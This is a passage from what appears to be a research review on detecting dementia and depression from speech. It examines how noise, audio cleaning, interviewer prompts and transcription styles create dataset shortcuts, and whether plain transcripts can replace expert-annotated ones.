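| Cleaned with program 1 | 75.4% | 27.7% |
| Cleaned with program 2 | 76.1% | 35.6% |
| All emotions' noises mixed in | 48.0% | 47.8% |

The researchers also cleaned the test clips in the middle column for the two models trained on cleaned audio. Those models scored about 16 points higher than the model trained only on clean speech. The extra accuracy must come from traces of the noise, because nothing else was added to the clips. With louder noise, accuracy reached 85%.

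This may explain how cleaning can remove most of the signal from the Pitt silences but leave the bias, since traces of the noise can remain in the words. The effect may differ in size in the Pitt corpus, where noise and diagnosis are probably less closely linked and the organisers used different software.

Cleaning can also remove speech the model needs. Heitz, Schneider and Langer (2024), in *Linguistic Features Extracted by GPT-4 Improve Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, found that noise removal had cut significant stretches of speech from ADReSS. Several files contained little or no intelligible speech from the participant, so the team used the original Pitt audio instead. Automatic quality ratings can miss this damage. The software that Sun and colleagues used rated the speech in ADReSS slightly higher on average than the speech in the original Pitt recordings (3.09 vs. 2.98).

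### Do models trained on cleaned speech work elsewhere?

Sun and colleagues trained models on five versions of the Pitt recordings: the 552 originals, DementiaBank's cleaned copies of them, ADReSS, ADReSSo and the uncleaned ADReSS-M. The simplest of their three kinds of model used 25 acoustic features. The second used embeddings from XLS-R, a speech model trained on many languages, and the third also learned which of XLS-R's internal layers to rely on. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds and never put the same speaker in both the training and test data. For an external test, they used the Lu corpus, which contains uncleaned recordings of other people describing the Cookie Theft picture.

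In internal tests, the third model did slightly better on the cleaned Pitt recordings than on the originals, and better still on ADReSS and ADReSSo. Training on the original recordings gave the best result on Lu, a macro-F1 of 0.745. Training on ADReSSo also gave fairly good results on Lu, but only with this kind of model.

These comparisons change several things at once, since ADReSS and ADReSSo are smaller and matched as well as cleaned. Size or selection clearly matters, because models trained on ADReSS-M, which is uncleaned, generally did worse on Lu than models trained on all the original recordings.

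The team therefore ran another experiment in which only the cleaning varied. They cleaned all the original Pitt recordings with five different programs, cleaned Lu with the same five, and compared every combination:

| Training audio | Lu audio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Best of all, macro-F1 0.745 |
| Original | Cleaned | Usually better than cleaning both |
| Cleaned | Cleaned with the same program | Better than cleaning only the training audio, for all five programs |
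| Cleaned | Original | Worse than cleaning both, for all five programs |

Cleaning does harm partly because a model trained on cleaned speech does worse on speech that sounds different. But cleaning both the training and test sets did not restore the original performance, so the cleaning probably also removes or distorts useful information.

The mismatch is a practical problem for anyone using the benchmarks. The organisers never published their exact cleaning procedure, so a clinic can't prepare its recordings the same way.

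Lu has only 56 recordings. A score of 0.745 means the model classified about 42 of them correctly, and the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from roughly 62% to 84%. Repeating the training with five seeds doesn't narrow that interval, because the test recordings stay the same. The results point in the same direction across five programs and three kinds of model, which is better evidence than any single score, but they all depend on the same 56 recordings.

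One result in a companion paper, *Robust Cross-Domain Speech-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection via Iterative Adversarial Self-Training* (Sun, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. The researchers cut the Lu recordings into 74 clips. With XLS-R left unchanged, a model trained on ADReSS classified 51 clips correctly, and one trained on Pitt classified 43. The other two kinds of model did better when trained on Pitt.

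The original recordings worked best even though their background noise can reveal the diagnosis almost perfectly, probably because the models in the main study barely learned to use that noise. They scored lower in internal testing on the original Pitt recordings than on ADReSS. In contrast, the model of Liu and colleagues scored 97.2% on the Pitt originals and 80.7% on ADReSS.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their speech model, while Sun and colleagues left XLS-R unchanged. As on UA-Speech, the unchanged model may have missed a noise cue that a fine-tuned one would detect. Removing the noise might help a model that relies on it, but a model that doesn't use the noise gains nothing and may lose useful detail. Checking this would require fine-tuning the same model on the original and the cleaned recordings and testing both versions on Lu, which neither team did.

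### Cleaned speech and audio-language models

Audio-language models take both sound and text as input and can be used to answer questions about a recording. Sun and colleagues tested whether five of them could identify speakers with dementia without being trained on the task. Most could not tell the groups apart. Qwen2-Audio classified nearly everyone as healthy, and Audio Flamingo 3 classified nearly everyone as having dementia. Only Kimi-Audio consistently did better than always choosing the larger group, though not on the Lu dataset.

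Kimi-Audio's answers changed markedly when the team gave it cleaned versions of the same recordings. Its published F1 scores correspond to roughly these counts:

| Recordings | Audio | Answer "dementia" | Controls wrongly called "dementia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 552 from Pitt (309 dementia) | Original | 253 | 64 of 243 |
| Same | Cleaned | 430 | 160 of 243 |
| 237 from ADReSSo (122 dementia) | Original | 107 | 28 of 115 |
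| Same | Cleaned | 175 | 67 of 115 |

Dataset size and matching can't explain this shift, because the model was not trained on these datasets and the people are the same in each pair. Adding the transcript to the audio did not help, as the F1 score for controls was 0.67 on the original Pitt recordings and 0.23 on the cleaned ones. Giving the model two labelled examples didn't remove the bias either.

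The experiment does not show why the model is biased towards "dementia". Missing speech is one possibility, since a recording with words cut out could sound like someone who trails off or can't find a word.

### Other ways to remove the bias

*Mixing the noise.* When Amiri and Kodrasi mix each group's noise into the other group's recordings, they also have to match the signal-to-noise ratios. To do so, they multiply the added noise by this factor:

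factor = √(speech power of the recording that receives the noise / speech power of the recording it came from)

The improvement in Amiri and Kodrasi's Parkinson's experiment came from using the exact noise they had added. In practice, a team would have to estimate the noise from the gaps between words. When Amiri and Kodrasi did that, accuracy on clean speech was 67.4%, almost as high as with the exact noise. But accuracy on noisy speech was 76.3%, so the model still relied partly on the shortcut.

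In the emotion experiment, noise mixing removed the shortcut at the lower noise level, even when the noise was estimated. With louder noise, a 12-point gap remained between noisy and clean speech. Mixing also makes every recording noisier and does not correct for echo or microphone differences.

*Adversarial training.* This method adds a second classifier that tries to guess which dataset a recording came from. The part of the model that produces the features learns to help the diagnosis while making that guess fail:

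quantity to minimise = diagnosis error − λ × dataset-guessing error

The constant λ sets how strongly the model is trained to remove information about which dataset a recording came from. *Towards a Generalizable Speech Marker for Parkinson's Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes the usual implementation, a "gradient reversal layer" that flips the training signal from the second classifier.

In their companion paper, Sun and colleagues alternated this with self-training, in which a model labels new recordings and learns from its most confident labels. The method needs recordings from the new setting but not their diagnoses. Accuracy on Lu was between 50% and 69% without adaptation and between 69% and 88% with it.

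Those gains are uncertain. The unadapted models were tested on all 74 Lu clips, but every adapted score is a multiple of 1/16, which suggests a test set of 16 clips. For the best result, 14 out of 16, the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 97%. The paper also doesn't specify whether clips cut from the same recording could be in both the adaptation and the test data.

The second classifier makes Pitt and Lu recordings look alike, but the shortcut is a difference between patients and controls within Pitt. Hiding which dataset a recording came from might weaken that cue, though the method doesn't target it directly.

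*Removing a trait from the model.* Sheng and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to recognise dementia from transcripts and another to recognise the speaker's sex. They then identified the weights that had changed most in the second copy during training and set those weights to zero in the dementia model. This narrowed the gap between men's and women's false-alarm rates but made the model slightly worse at detecting dementia.

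The method requires a label for the trait. Sex is easy to label, but it is often impossible to label the room or microphone used for a recording from the 1980s. Recording conditions may also be harder to isolate inside a model. Kopar and colleagues found that noise and echo shifted their models' internal representations in various directions, so subtracting a single "noise direction" would probably not be enough.

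None of these repairs has been tested on a large scale with patients' speech. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2025), a review, found only a few small studies on making illness detection robust to recording conditions. Gauder and colleagues recommend avoiding the problem instead, either by recording everyone under strictly controlled conditions or by analysing only transcripts and other manually derived features when the audio is uneven.

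## Can transcripts and interviewers give the diagnosis away?

A model trained only on transcripts can't use hum or echo in the recordings to tell patients from controls. But it can still learn from how interviewers and transcribers behave instead of from signs of illness in the participant's own words. Interviewers talk more to people who struggle with the task, and transcribers don't always type patients' and controls' speech in the same way.

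### Prompts from the interviewer

Examiners should stay quiet during the Cookie Theft task, but some step in when a description is very short. According to *Language Impairment in Alzheimer's Disease*, this happened in the DementiaBank recordings, for example when someone's first answer was a single sentence. Heitz and colleagues report that interviewers in ADReSS ask patients questions such as "Is there anything else?" more often than they ask controls. A transcript that keeps the interviewer's turns therefore contains a clue to the diagnosis.

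In *Influence of the Interviewer on the Automatic Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease*, Pérez-Toro, Bayerl and colleagues (2021) measured how strong this clue is. They took the 166 training recordings of ADReSSo, from 87 patients and 79 controls, and used the organisers' timestamps to separate the speakers. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings. The table shows the best accuracy in five-fold cross-validation.

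| Speech given to the model | Text | Sound | Text and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both speakers | 81.3% | 81.1% | 85.5% |
| Participant only | 78.3% | 74.7% | 82.5% |
| Interviewer only | 70.6% | 77.8% | 76.5% |

The interviewer's words alone predicted the diagnosis with 70.6% accuracy. Some recordings had no marked interviewer speech, so the last row covers fewer people. The paper reports eight such recordings, but its percentages correspond to 13, all from controls. If 13 is correct, calling everyone a patient would be right for 87 of the remaining 153 recordings, or 57%, and the 95% confidence interval for the 70.6% would run from about 63% to 77%. The lack of marked interviewer speech would also be a clue to the diagnosis, since it occurred only in controls' recordings.

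Both the number and the length of the interviewers' turns differed significantly between patients and controls. Pérez-Toro and colleagues don't know whether the interviewers knew the diagnoses. They also point out that the sound of the interviewers' speech predicted the diagnosis better than their words did, so recording conditions may explain part of the result.

Sarawgi, Zulfikar and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Inductive Transfer Learning for Detection of Alzheimer's Dementia and its Severity*, trained a small neural network on only the order of speakers in each ADReSS transcript, given as a list of up to 32 entries that were either "participant" or "interviewer". It was 89% accurate in cross-validation. That figure is probably too high, because the team used the test part of each round to decide which version of the network to keep. Their full system, which combined this network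 with two others, scored 92% in cross-validation but only 83% on the 48 held-out people. They give no held-out score for speaker order alone.

Keeping the interviewer's turns doesn't always raise a model's score. In *Comparing Natural Language Processing Techniques for Alzheimer's Dementia Prediction in Spontaneous Speech*, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) trained eight models on ADReSS transcripts with and without those turns. In cross-validation, including them raised accuracy for two models, lowered it for five and made no difference for one. On the 48 held-out people, one model classified 39 correctly with the interviewer's turns and 37 without. The participants' words already predict the diagnosis fairly well, so adding the interviewer's may help little. To find out whether the interviewer's turns give away the diagnosis, a team should train a model on those turns alone.

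### Follow-up questions in depression interviews

In a longer interview, the interviewer's questions can also reveal the label. In the DAIC-WOZ depression dataset, an animated character called Ellie conducts the interviews, and a human operator chooses what she says from 191 fixed prompts. The labels come from a questionnaire about depressive symptoms.

In *DAIC-WOZ*, a paper on the dataset of that name, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained one set of models on the participants' answers and another on Ellie's prompts. The text models were either Longformer, a relative of BERT for long documents, or a graph network that connects interviews through the words they share. They were trained on 107 interviews and evaluated on 35, of which 12 were with depressed people. The table gives macro-F1 and the number of errors that the published scores imply.

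| Text given to the model | Longformer | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's answers | 0.72 (9 errors) | 0.85 (5 errors) |
| Ellie's prompts | 0.84 (5 errors) | 0.88 (4 errors) |
| Both, "depressed" only if the two models agree | 0.79 (6 errors) | 0.90 (3 errors) |

The team deliberately exploited the shortcut to reach 0.90, the highest score anyone had reported on this dataset from text alone.

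Ellie's prompts are standardised, but the operator chooses follow-up questions based on the person's answers. If someone says they have been diagnosed with depression, Ellie asks how long ago that was and whether they still go to therapy. The words that the graph network associated with depression were concentrated in this part of the interview. In one example, the network used four follow-up questions but not "Have you been diagnosed with depression?", which Ellie can ask anyone. Longformer scored 0.84 when Burdisso and colleagues trained it on only the second half of Ellie's prompts, where these follow-up questions usually come, and 0.60 when they trained it on only the first half.

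A model that recognises these follow-up questions has learned which participants reported a psychiatric history, not how depressed people talk. It would have no basis for a diagnosis in a clinic where the interviewer asks different questions.

In *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026), Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more datasets. The clearest result came from ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 controls. Longformer scored 0.98 with the interviewers' words and 0.79 with the participants' words, although the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible. Software transcribed these interviews, so its mistakes may have contributed to this result. In an excerpt from E-DAIC, which the team transcribed with the same software, the interviewer's lines include "Thanks for watching!", which the software almost certainly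 added.

The researchers also tested their DAIC-WOZ models on 47 more interviews, and the advantage of using Ellie's prompts mostly disappeared. The graph network scored 0.62 with the prompts and 0.59 with the answers, while Longformer scored 0.53 with the prompts and 0.68 with the answers. The earlier scores were inflated because the team had chosen each model's settings based on its performance on the 35 evaluation interviews. The follow-up questions carry information about the label, but these small datasets can't reliably show how much a model gains from them.

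### Two transcript styles in PROCESS-2

PROCESS-2 avoids differences between interviewers because a virtual agent gives everyone the same instructions, but its transcripts are not uniform. Pahar and colleagues had several people type them, including professional transcribers and some of the researchers, and released the files as they were. Zhao and colleagues found two styles among the transcripts of the picture descriptions, one that marks pauses and fillers and one in plain prose.

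| | Healthy | MCI | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked transcripts | 99 | 124 | 38 |
| Plain transcripts | 101 | 26 | 12 |
| Share that are plain | 50.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| Fillers per 100 words, marked | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Fillers per 100 words, plain | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Median number of words, marked | 163 | 127 | 120 |
| Median number of words, plain | 139 | 115 | 117 |

A model that called every plain transcript healthy and every marked one impaired would be right for 50.5% of the healthy people and 76% of those with dementia, a UAR of 0.63. The same rule has a UAR of 0.67 for telling healthy people from those with MCI. A language model could learn this rule from a few brackets, without using anything the person said about the picture.

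Zhao and colleagues suspect that the healthy people with plain transcripts were recruited separately, because none of them has an MMSE score. All 24 healthy participants with a score have marked transcripts, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million times if transcript style and testing were unrelated. Pahar and colleagues recruited through both memory clinics and volunteer registries, but they don't link either route to a transcript style.

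If the two styles do come from different streams, the people and their equipment may differ too. Zhao and colleagues found that recordings extend to slightly higher frequencies in one style than in the other, which suggests that recording setups varied somewhat.

Transcription style can also reverse a clinical finding. Healthy people use more fillers than people with dementia in the marked transcripts, but far fewer in the plain ones. The plain figure for dementia comes from only 12 people, but the low rate among healthy speakers probably means that some transcribers left fillers out. A researcher who pooled the two styles could wrongly conclude that dementia makes people say "um" more often, when the difference came from the transcription style.

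Some transcripts also show that someone else was in the room. Zhao and colleagues found another speaker, or a note about one, in 17 of the 400. Fourteen of those 17 participants had MCI, one had dementia and two were healthy. A speaker label such as "Oth:" is rare but strongly associated with impairment.

### Codes that depend on the transcriber's judgement

Some CHAT codes depend on the transcriber's judgment. To use the error code `[*]`, a transcriber has to decide whether "jug" for "jar" is a slip or a loose choice of word. A transcriber who knows that the speaker has dementia may expect errors and mark more of them.

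Suppose patients and controls both use four words per description that might or might not be errors, and a transcriber marks 60% of them as errors for patients but 40% for controls. The transcripts will contain an average of 2.4 errors per description for patients and 1.6 for controls, although both groups spoke equally well. A model trained on these codes would partly learn the transcriber's expectations, and testing it on other transcripts from the same dataset wouldn't reveal the problem.

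The usual safeguard is blinding, or keeping the diagnosis from the transcriber. Mueller, Koscik and colleagues (2018), in *Declines in Connected Language Are Associated with Very Early Mild Cognitive Impairment*, did this for descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture from 264 people in Wisconsin. Three raters also worked on 15% of the samples, and their agreement was 92.4% for the transcription and 98% for codes marking pieces of picture content. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for error codes, where a transcriber's expectations matter most.

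Transcribers can agree much more on some coding tasks than on others. *Spoken language outcome measures for treatment studies in Down syndrome* checked agreement on only ten transcripts. Blinded transcribers agreed 90% of the time on which utterances contained a disruption, such as a false start, but 76% of the time on the exact number of meaningful word parts.

There seems to be no published evidence on whether the Pitt corpus transcribers knew the diagnoses or how often they agreed with each other. The error codes may be fair, but nobody can confirm that from the published record. A team could test this by having blinded transcribers recode a sample and checking whether the gap in coded errors between patients and controls shrinks. However, a blinded transcriber may still guess the diagnosis from the speech.

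Finished CHAT files can also contain the diagnosis. Searle and colleagues extracted each person's age, sex, diagnosis and MMSE score from the ADReSS transcript files before training. Anyone who later adds codes to such a file can see the diagnosis, and a team that forgets to remove the header can pass it to a language model.

### Removing the cues

The simplest fix is to keep only the participant's turns. *To BERT or Not To BERT* (2020) describes this approach for the ADReSS transcripts. Heitz and colleagues removed the interviewer from both the transcripts and the audio, and Zhao and colleagues did the same for Pitt.

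Removing the interviewer's questions still leaves the answers, though. In the study by Heitz and colleagues, one patient's cleaned transcript still contains the reply "no I don't see anything else going on over here". A model could learn that such replies are more common among patients. Similarly, removing Ellie's questions from DAIC-WOZ leaves participants' answers about therapy in the transcripts.

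To make the PROCESS-2 transcripts alike, Zhao and colleagues removed other speakers' turns, all notes in brackets and all fillers. They also replaced curly quotation marks with straight ones. They put everything except "I" in lower case because deleting an "Um" from the start of a sentence leaves the next word in lower case, which would have identified transcripts in the marked style.

For Pitt, the researchers made one version of the transcripts without the codes and another that describes pauses and self-corrections in ordinary words. The second version still leaves out the error codes because they depend on the transcriber's judgement.

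This cleaning can remove a detail from every transcript but can't restore one that a transcriber never typed. If the transcribers who wrote plain prose also skipped repeated words, the marked transcripts will still contain more repetitions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the link between transcription style and diagnosis may remain.

They also divided the participants so that both parts of the data had a similar mix of transcript styles. This prevents an accidental imbalance, but a model can still use style as a shortcut. Scoring each style separately is a much better check, because a model can't use style to tell the groups apart when all the transcripts in a comparison have the same style.

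Two of the audio-language models that Zhao and colleagues tested did reasonably well with transcripts alone. Gemma-4-12B had a UAR of 0.71 on the marked transcripts and 0.73 on the plain ones, and Voxtral-Small-24B had 0.68 and 0.85. Style can't explain these scores, but the plain test set has only five people with dementia, so classifying one of them differently changes the UAR by 0.10. The models also weren't trained on PROCESS-2, so they couldn't have learned its link between style and diagnosis. Classifiers trained on the dataset can learn it, so they need the check more.

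### When a prompt is a symptom

Removing the interviewer's turns also discards clinical evidence. Stopping after one sentence and needing encouragement may be a sign of dementia, and Sarawgi and colleagues used speaker order to measure how often participants lost their train of thought. But interviewers in the Pitt recordings could have prompted participants because of the participants' silence, their own expectations, or both.

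Future studies can separate these causes if interviewers prompt participants by a fixed rule. In the Wisconsin study, examiners gave a scripted prompt, "Do you see anything else going on?", only when a description was unusually brief, such as one or two sentences. *MindBridge* (2026), which describes a tool for monitoring cognition, recommends recording redirections as part of the task conditions because they change what the participant talks about.

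Researchers could then keep the number of prompts as a separate measure and report a model's accuracy with and without it. If the interviewers follow the rule and don't know the diagnosis, the number of prompts reflects how much help the participant needed.

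## Can plain transcripts replace expert-annotated ones?

Plain transcripts can probably replace expert-annotated ones for training a classifier, as long as they keep every word the person said, including repeated words and false starts. Mehdoui and colleagues report that plain transcripts of the Pitt recordings worked better than transcripts with CHAT codes, and conclude that accurate dementia detection doesn't strictly need expensive annotation. Their evidence is too weak to show that plain text is better, and other experiments suggest that marking long pauses can help a little.

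### The comparison on the Pitt corpus

Mehdoui and colleagues trained the same classifiers on two versions of the transcripts, one with the codes and one without. A pretrained model (GPT, BERT or CLIP) converted each transcript into an embedding. CLIP matches pictures with captions, and the team used only the part that handles text. CLAP, an audio model, converted the recording into another embedding. To combine words and sound, the team added the two embeddings number by number.

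The classifier then compares each recording with ten others, five from people with dementia and five from controls. It does this with cross-attention, which gives each of the ten examples a weight:

weight of example i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

The network computes q, a list of d numbers, from the new recording and kᵢ, a list of the same length, from example i. The better an example matches the new recording, the larger its weight. The network adds the weighted average of the examples to the new recording's embedding, and a few small layers turn the result into a diagnosis. The team varied the ten examples during training so that the network would not depend on any particular set.

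They repeated the test ten times. Each time, they set aside a random 30% of the dementia recordings and an equal number of control recordings, and kept each person's recordings on the same side of the split. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Input | Annotated | Plain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT text | 78.9% | 82.0% | +3.1 |
| BERT text | 76.7% | 79.5% | +2.8 |
| CLIP text | 72.0% | 75.6% | +3.6 |
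| GPT text and audio | 80.3% | 83.3% | +3.0 |
| BERT text and audio | 79.2% | 81.7% | +2.4 |
| CLIP text and audio | 73.2% | 78.8% | +5.6 |
| Audio only | 71.1% | 71.1% | 0 |

Plain text did better in all six comparisons that involved text, but these are weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be, because they all used the same people and transcripts. If the plain versions of a few borderline transcripts happened to be easier to classify, several models could benefit.

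Mehdoui and colleagues also tried five general-purpose language models without training them on the task. The prompt listed typical signs of dementia and included ten example cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest F1 score (68.2%), followed by Claude 3 (67.8%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (66.8%), GPT-4o (65.0%) and Gemini Pro (60.0%). These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. All five received only plain transcripts, so this experiment can't show whether annotation helps.

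### What the "raw" transcripts still contain

People in Pittsburgh, not speech recognition software, typed the "raw" transcripts in this study from the recordings, and the researchers later removed the codes. The result therefore applies only to adding codes to a typed transcript, not to the typing or the diagnoses.

The researchers don't specify exactly what they removed. They probably kept fillers, since the prompt for the language models mentions "uh" and "um" as possible signs of dementia. The details matter because some codes stand for spoken words. In CHAT, a transcriber can write `bushes [x 3]` when someone says "bushes" three times. Deleting everything in brackets erases the repetition. Farzana, Deshpande and Parde (2022), in *How You Say It Matters*, avoided this by typing out the repeated words before removing the codes.

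### Why more information could give a lower score

Deleting the codes from an annotated transcript produces the plain version, so the annotated transcript contains all the same information. An ideal classifier with unlimited training data would therefore do at least as well with the annotated version. If a real classifier does worse with it, either the difference is due to chance or the classifier has trouble using text in that form.

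Mehdoui and colleagues suggest that the codes make classification harder because they mark behaviour that also occurs in healthy people. That may be part of the explanation, but healthy people also say "um", which plain transcripts include. A classifier with enough examples would learn to give such codes little weight.

The format of the codes is a more likely cause. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, where sequences such as `[//]` and `&-um` rarely appear, and it treats every punctuation mark as a separate unit. The invented CHAT sentence about the boy and the cookies has 16 spoken words, but BERT would split it into about 41 units, 25 of which come from the codes. The resulting embedding has to represent the codes as well as the description of the picture, and a few hundred recordings provide little data for learning what the codes mean.

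CLIP's standard text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, and many Cookie Theft descriptions are longer than that even without codes. Unless the team split the transcripts, adding codes would have pushed some of the speaker's words out of the input. This would help explain why CLIP had the largest differences.

Transcriber bias can't explain the result, because codes that gave away the diagnosis would have raised the score of the annotated version.

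### Could a three-point difference be luck?

The paper reports no confidence intervals and no external test. Since the two versions classify the same recordings, the uncertainty depends on how often one is right and the other wrong:

standard error of the difference = √((d − g²) / n)

Here, n is the number of test recordings, g is the difference in accuracy and d is the share of recordings that only one version classifies correctly. The paper doesn't report d, but 15% is a reasonable guess for two classifiers that are each about 80% accurate. The test set, made up of 30% of the dementia recordings and an equal number of controls, has about 186 recordings. With these values, a difference of three points has a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to +8.5 points.

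Ten splits reduce the uncertainty, but they all draw on the same 552 recordings from 293 people. The interval narrows to between −0.2 and +6.2 if every recording counts as independent, or between −1.4 and +7.4 if each person counts only once. Both intervals extend below zero, so the annotated version could be slightly better.

The published figures may not be averages over ten splits. Of the 13 models' recall figures, 11 are whole multiples of 1/168, which would be unlikely for averages. They look like results from a single test set of 168 recordings. If so, GPT with audio classified 140 recordings correctly using plain transcripts and 135 using annotated ones. If the two versions disagreed on 25 recordings, a difference of at least five would arise by chance about 42% of the time.

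A study would need about 1,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points if the versions gave different results for 15% of them, or about 870 if the results differed for 10%. The Pitt corpus is too small to detect a difference of that size reliably.

### Turning the codes into ordinary words

If the format is the problem, codes written in plain English should do less harm. Zhao and colleagues tested something close to this in October 2026. Their annotated version of the Pitt transcripts replaced `(.)` with "(short pause)" and `[//]` with "[self-correction]", and began with a short note explaining the notation. It also included fillers and broken-off words, which the clean version left out. Both versions kept repeated words.

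They gave each version, together with the participant's audio, to eight audio-language models that had no training on the task. The test set had one recording each from 67 people with dementia and 40 controls. Three of the models gave nearly everyone the same diagnosis or did little better than chance with both versions. For the other five, the published scores imply these counts:

| Model | UAR, clean | UAR, annotated | Patients detected (of 67) | Controls wrongly flagged (of 40) |
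|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.746 | 0.749 | 48 → 40 | 9 → 4 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.668 | 0.684 | 56 → 38 | 20 → 8 |
| MiniCPM-o | 0.630 | 0.660 | 56 → 55 | 23 → 20 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.636 | 0.638 | 50 → 42 | 19 → 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.736 | 0.582 | 45 → 11 | 8 → 0 |

Only the fall for Qwen2.5-Omni was statistically significant. With the annotated transcripts, it called 96 of the 107 people healthy.

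Annotation made all five models less likely to call someone impaired, whether or not the person had dementia. The UAR can hide this shift. Gemma-4's UAR barely changed, but with annotated transcripts the model missed 29 patients instead of 11 and wrongly flagged 8 controls instead of 20. Notes about pauses and self-corrections might be expected to have the opposite effect, and it isn't clear why they didn't. A clinic that changed its transcription style would have to recheck the model's threshold.

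Zhao and colleagues also report scores for 297 other Pitt recordings, from 156 people. On these recordings, annotation lowered the UAR of all four models scored with and without it, from 0.751 to 0.683 for Qwen3-Omni, from 0.736 to 0.682 for MiniCPM-o, from 0.663 to 0.639 for Gemma-4 and from 0.615 to 0.589 for Kimi-Audio. The small gains on the 107 test recordings therefore look like chance.

These results agree with those of Mehdoui and colleagues. Annotation did not help, even in a readable form. But the models also received the audio, which contains the pauses, so part of the annotation was redundant. Zhao and colleagues didn't test annotated transcripts without audio. The models also had no training on the task, so they couldn't learn how the annotations relate to the diagnosis.

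The ordinary words are informative by themselves. On the same data, a simple classifier trained only on counts of words and word pairs in the transcripts had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the audio-language models' own answers.

### Evidence that marking pauses helps

The best-known evidence for annotation comes from Yuan and colleagues, who marked pauses in the ADReSS transcripts and trained BERT and a similar model, ERNIE, on them. In an editorial, Luz and colleagues report that accuracy rose to 89.6% with ERNIE, or 43 of the 48 test cases. The people with dementia paused more than the controls, and they said "um" much less often than "uh". *Integrating Pause Information with Word Embeddings in Language Models* (2025) repeats the experiment, and BERT again did better with pauses than without, but the study also used ADReSS, so the people were the same.

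In *Dementia Detection by In-Text Pause Encoding*, Soleimani, Gou and colleagues (2024) report a much larger gain. They removed all codes and fillers from 548 Pitt transcripts and trained BERT on the text. They then added the pauses back in various ways, such as putting each one where it occurred or listing them all in order at the end. F1 rose from 0.42 with plain text to 0.88 with the pauses listed at the end.

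The plain-text score is suspiciously low. BERT's accuracy was 56%, which a model could match by diagnosing everyone with dementia, because 305 of the 548 recordings come from people who have it. Other teams get about 80% from similar transcripts. BERT's training on the plain text had failed, and the pauses may simply have made the training easier.

The team's follow-up, *The Impact of Pause and Filler Words Encoding on Dementia Detection* (2024), supports this explanation. The researchers again used contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar embeddings to texts with the same diagnosis and different embeddings to texts with different diagnoses. With this method, plain text without pauses or fillers reached 85% accuracy, adding fillers raised it to 86%, and the best combination of pauses and fillers reached 87%. That is a gain of about two points, not thirty, and even this gain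 is uncertain because scores varied by four to eight points between test folds.

Leaving pauses where they occurred did not reliably help either. It raised accuracy from 56% to 74% in the earlier paper but lowered it from 58% to 50% in the follow-up, which used nearly the same data and model. With results this unstable, a single comparison between plain and annotated text is not enough to rely on.

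### Testing one kind of code at a time

Studies that remove all codes at once can't show which of them matter. In *Utilising speech-derived biomarkers to detect Alzheimer's disease with BERT-based language models*, Khanna, Ho and colleagues (2026) made five versions of a set of 486 Pitt transcripts, half from people with Alzheimer's disease and half from controls. They trained BERT and two smaller related models on each version. The table gives the average over the three models in five-fold cross-validation.

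| Codes kept | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.806 | 0.908 |
| Fillers and word fragments | 0.800 | 0.901 |
| Long pauses | 0.833 | 0.915 |
| Unintelligible words | 0.809 | 0.904 |
| All of these | 0.804 | 0.900 |

Of the annotation codes, only the one for long pauses clearly raised the score, and adding the others cancelled the gain. This could explain why a fully annotated transcript can do no better than a plain one even though it contains a useful code.

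The average F1 gain of 0.027 corresponds to about 13 of the 486 recordings. The gain was 0.050 for BERT, 0.026 for ALBERT and 0.005 for DistilBERT. The AUC rose by less than 0.01, so the models became only slightly better at ranking patients above controls. Part of the F1 gain may therefore depend on where the classification threshold happened to fall.

Khanna and colleagues report that the improvement over plain text is statistically significant (p = 0.006). Their test treats the 15 scores from three models and five folds as separate observations, although all three models classified the same people. They also grouped recordings by file name, and Pitt has a separate file for each visit. They state that no participant was in both the training and test data, but grouping by file wouldn't prevent that for people with more than one visit. This probably inflated all five scores, so it affects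 the comparison less than the scores themselves.

The result for long pauses is also clinically plausible. Khanna and colleagues cite earlier work in which silences longer than two seconds were almost absent in healthy older people and became more common as dementia progressed. Short pauses and fillers, by contrast, occur in everyone's speech.

### Keep the repeated words, even without the codes

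Removing a code is different from removing the speech it marks. Farzana and colleagues showed this with the 108 people in the ADReSS training set. All their transcripts were free of codes, but some versions also left out the repeated or abandoned words that the codes had marked. They trained BERT on each version and averaged three runs of five-fold cross-validation:

| Transcript | Accuracy |
|---|---|
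| All spoken words | 84.3% |
| Without repeated words | 79.7% |
| Without words the speaker corrected | 78.7% |
| Without either | 78.7% |

The drop of 5.6 points amounts to six people, so its exact size is uncertain. The researchers also didn't delete an equal number of random words for comparison, so part of the drop could come from having less text. But the repeated words probably do carry information. People with Alzheimer's disease repeated single words 96 times in these recordings, compared with 29 times for the controls. They repeated or corrected words and phrases 238 times in total, compared with 127 for the controls.

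A plain transcript is a reasonable substitute for an annotated one as long as it is verbatim and hasn't been tidied up for easy reading. Many transcription services and programs tidy speech by default, so a team has to request transcripts that keep every false start.

### Marking pauses without a human coder

Pauses are also among the easiest annotations to automate. *Leveraging Prompt Learning and Pause Encoding for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2024) describes a common method based on forced alignment, in which software matches a finished transcript to the recording and finds where each word starts and ends. The gaps between words are the pauses. The procedure, which follows Yuan and colleagues, is simple:

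1. Remove all punctuation from the transcript.
2. Align the words with the recording and measure the gaps.
3. Insert a comma for a gap of less than half a second, a full stop for one of up to two seconds, and an ellipsis for anything longer.

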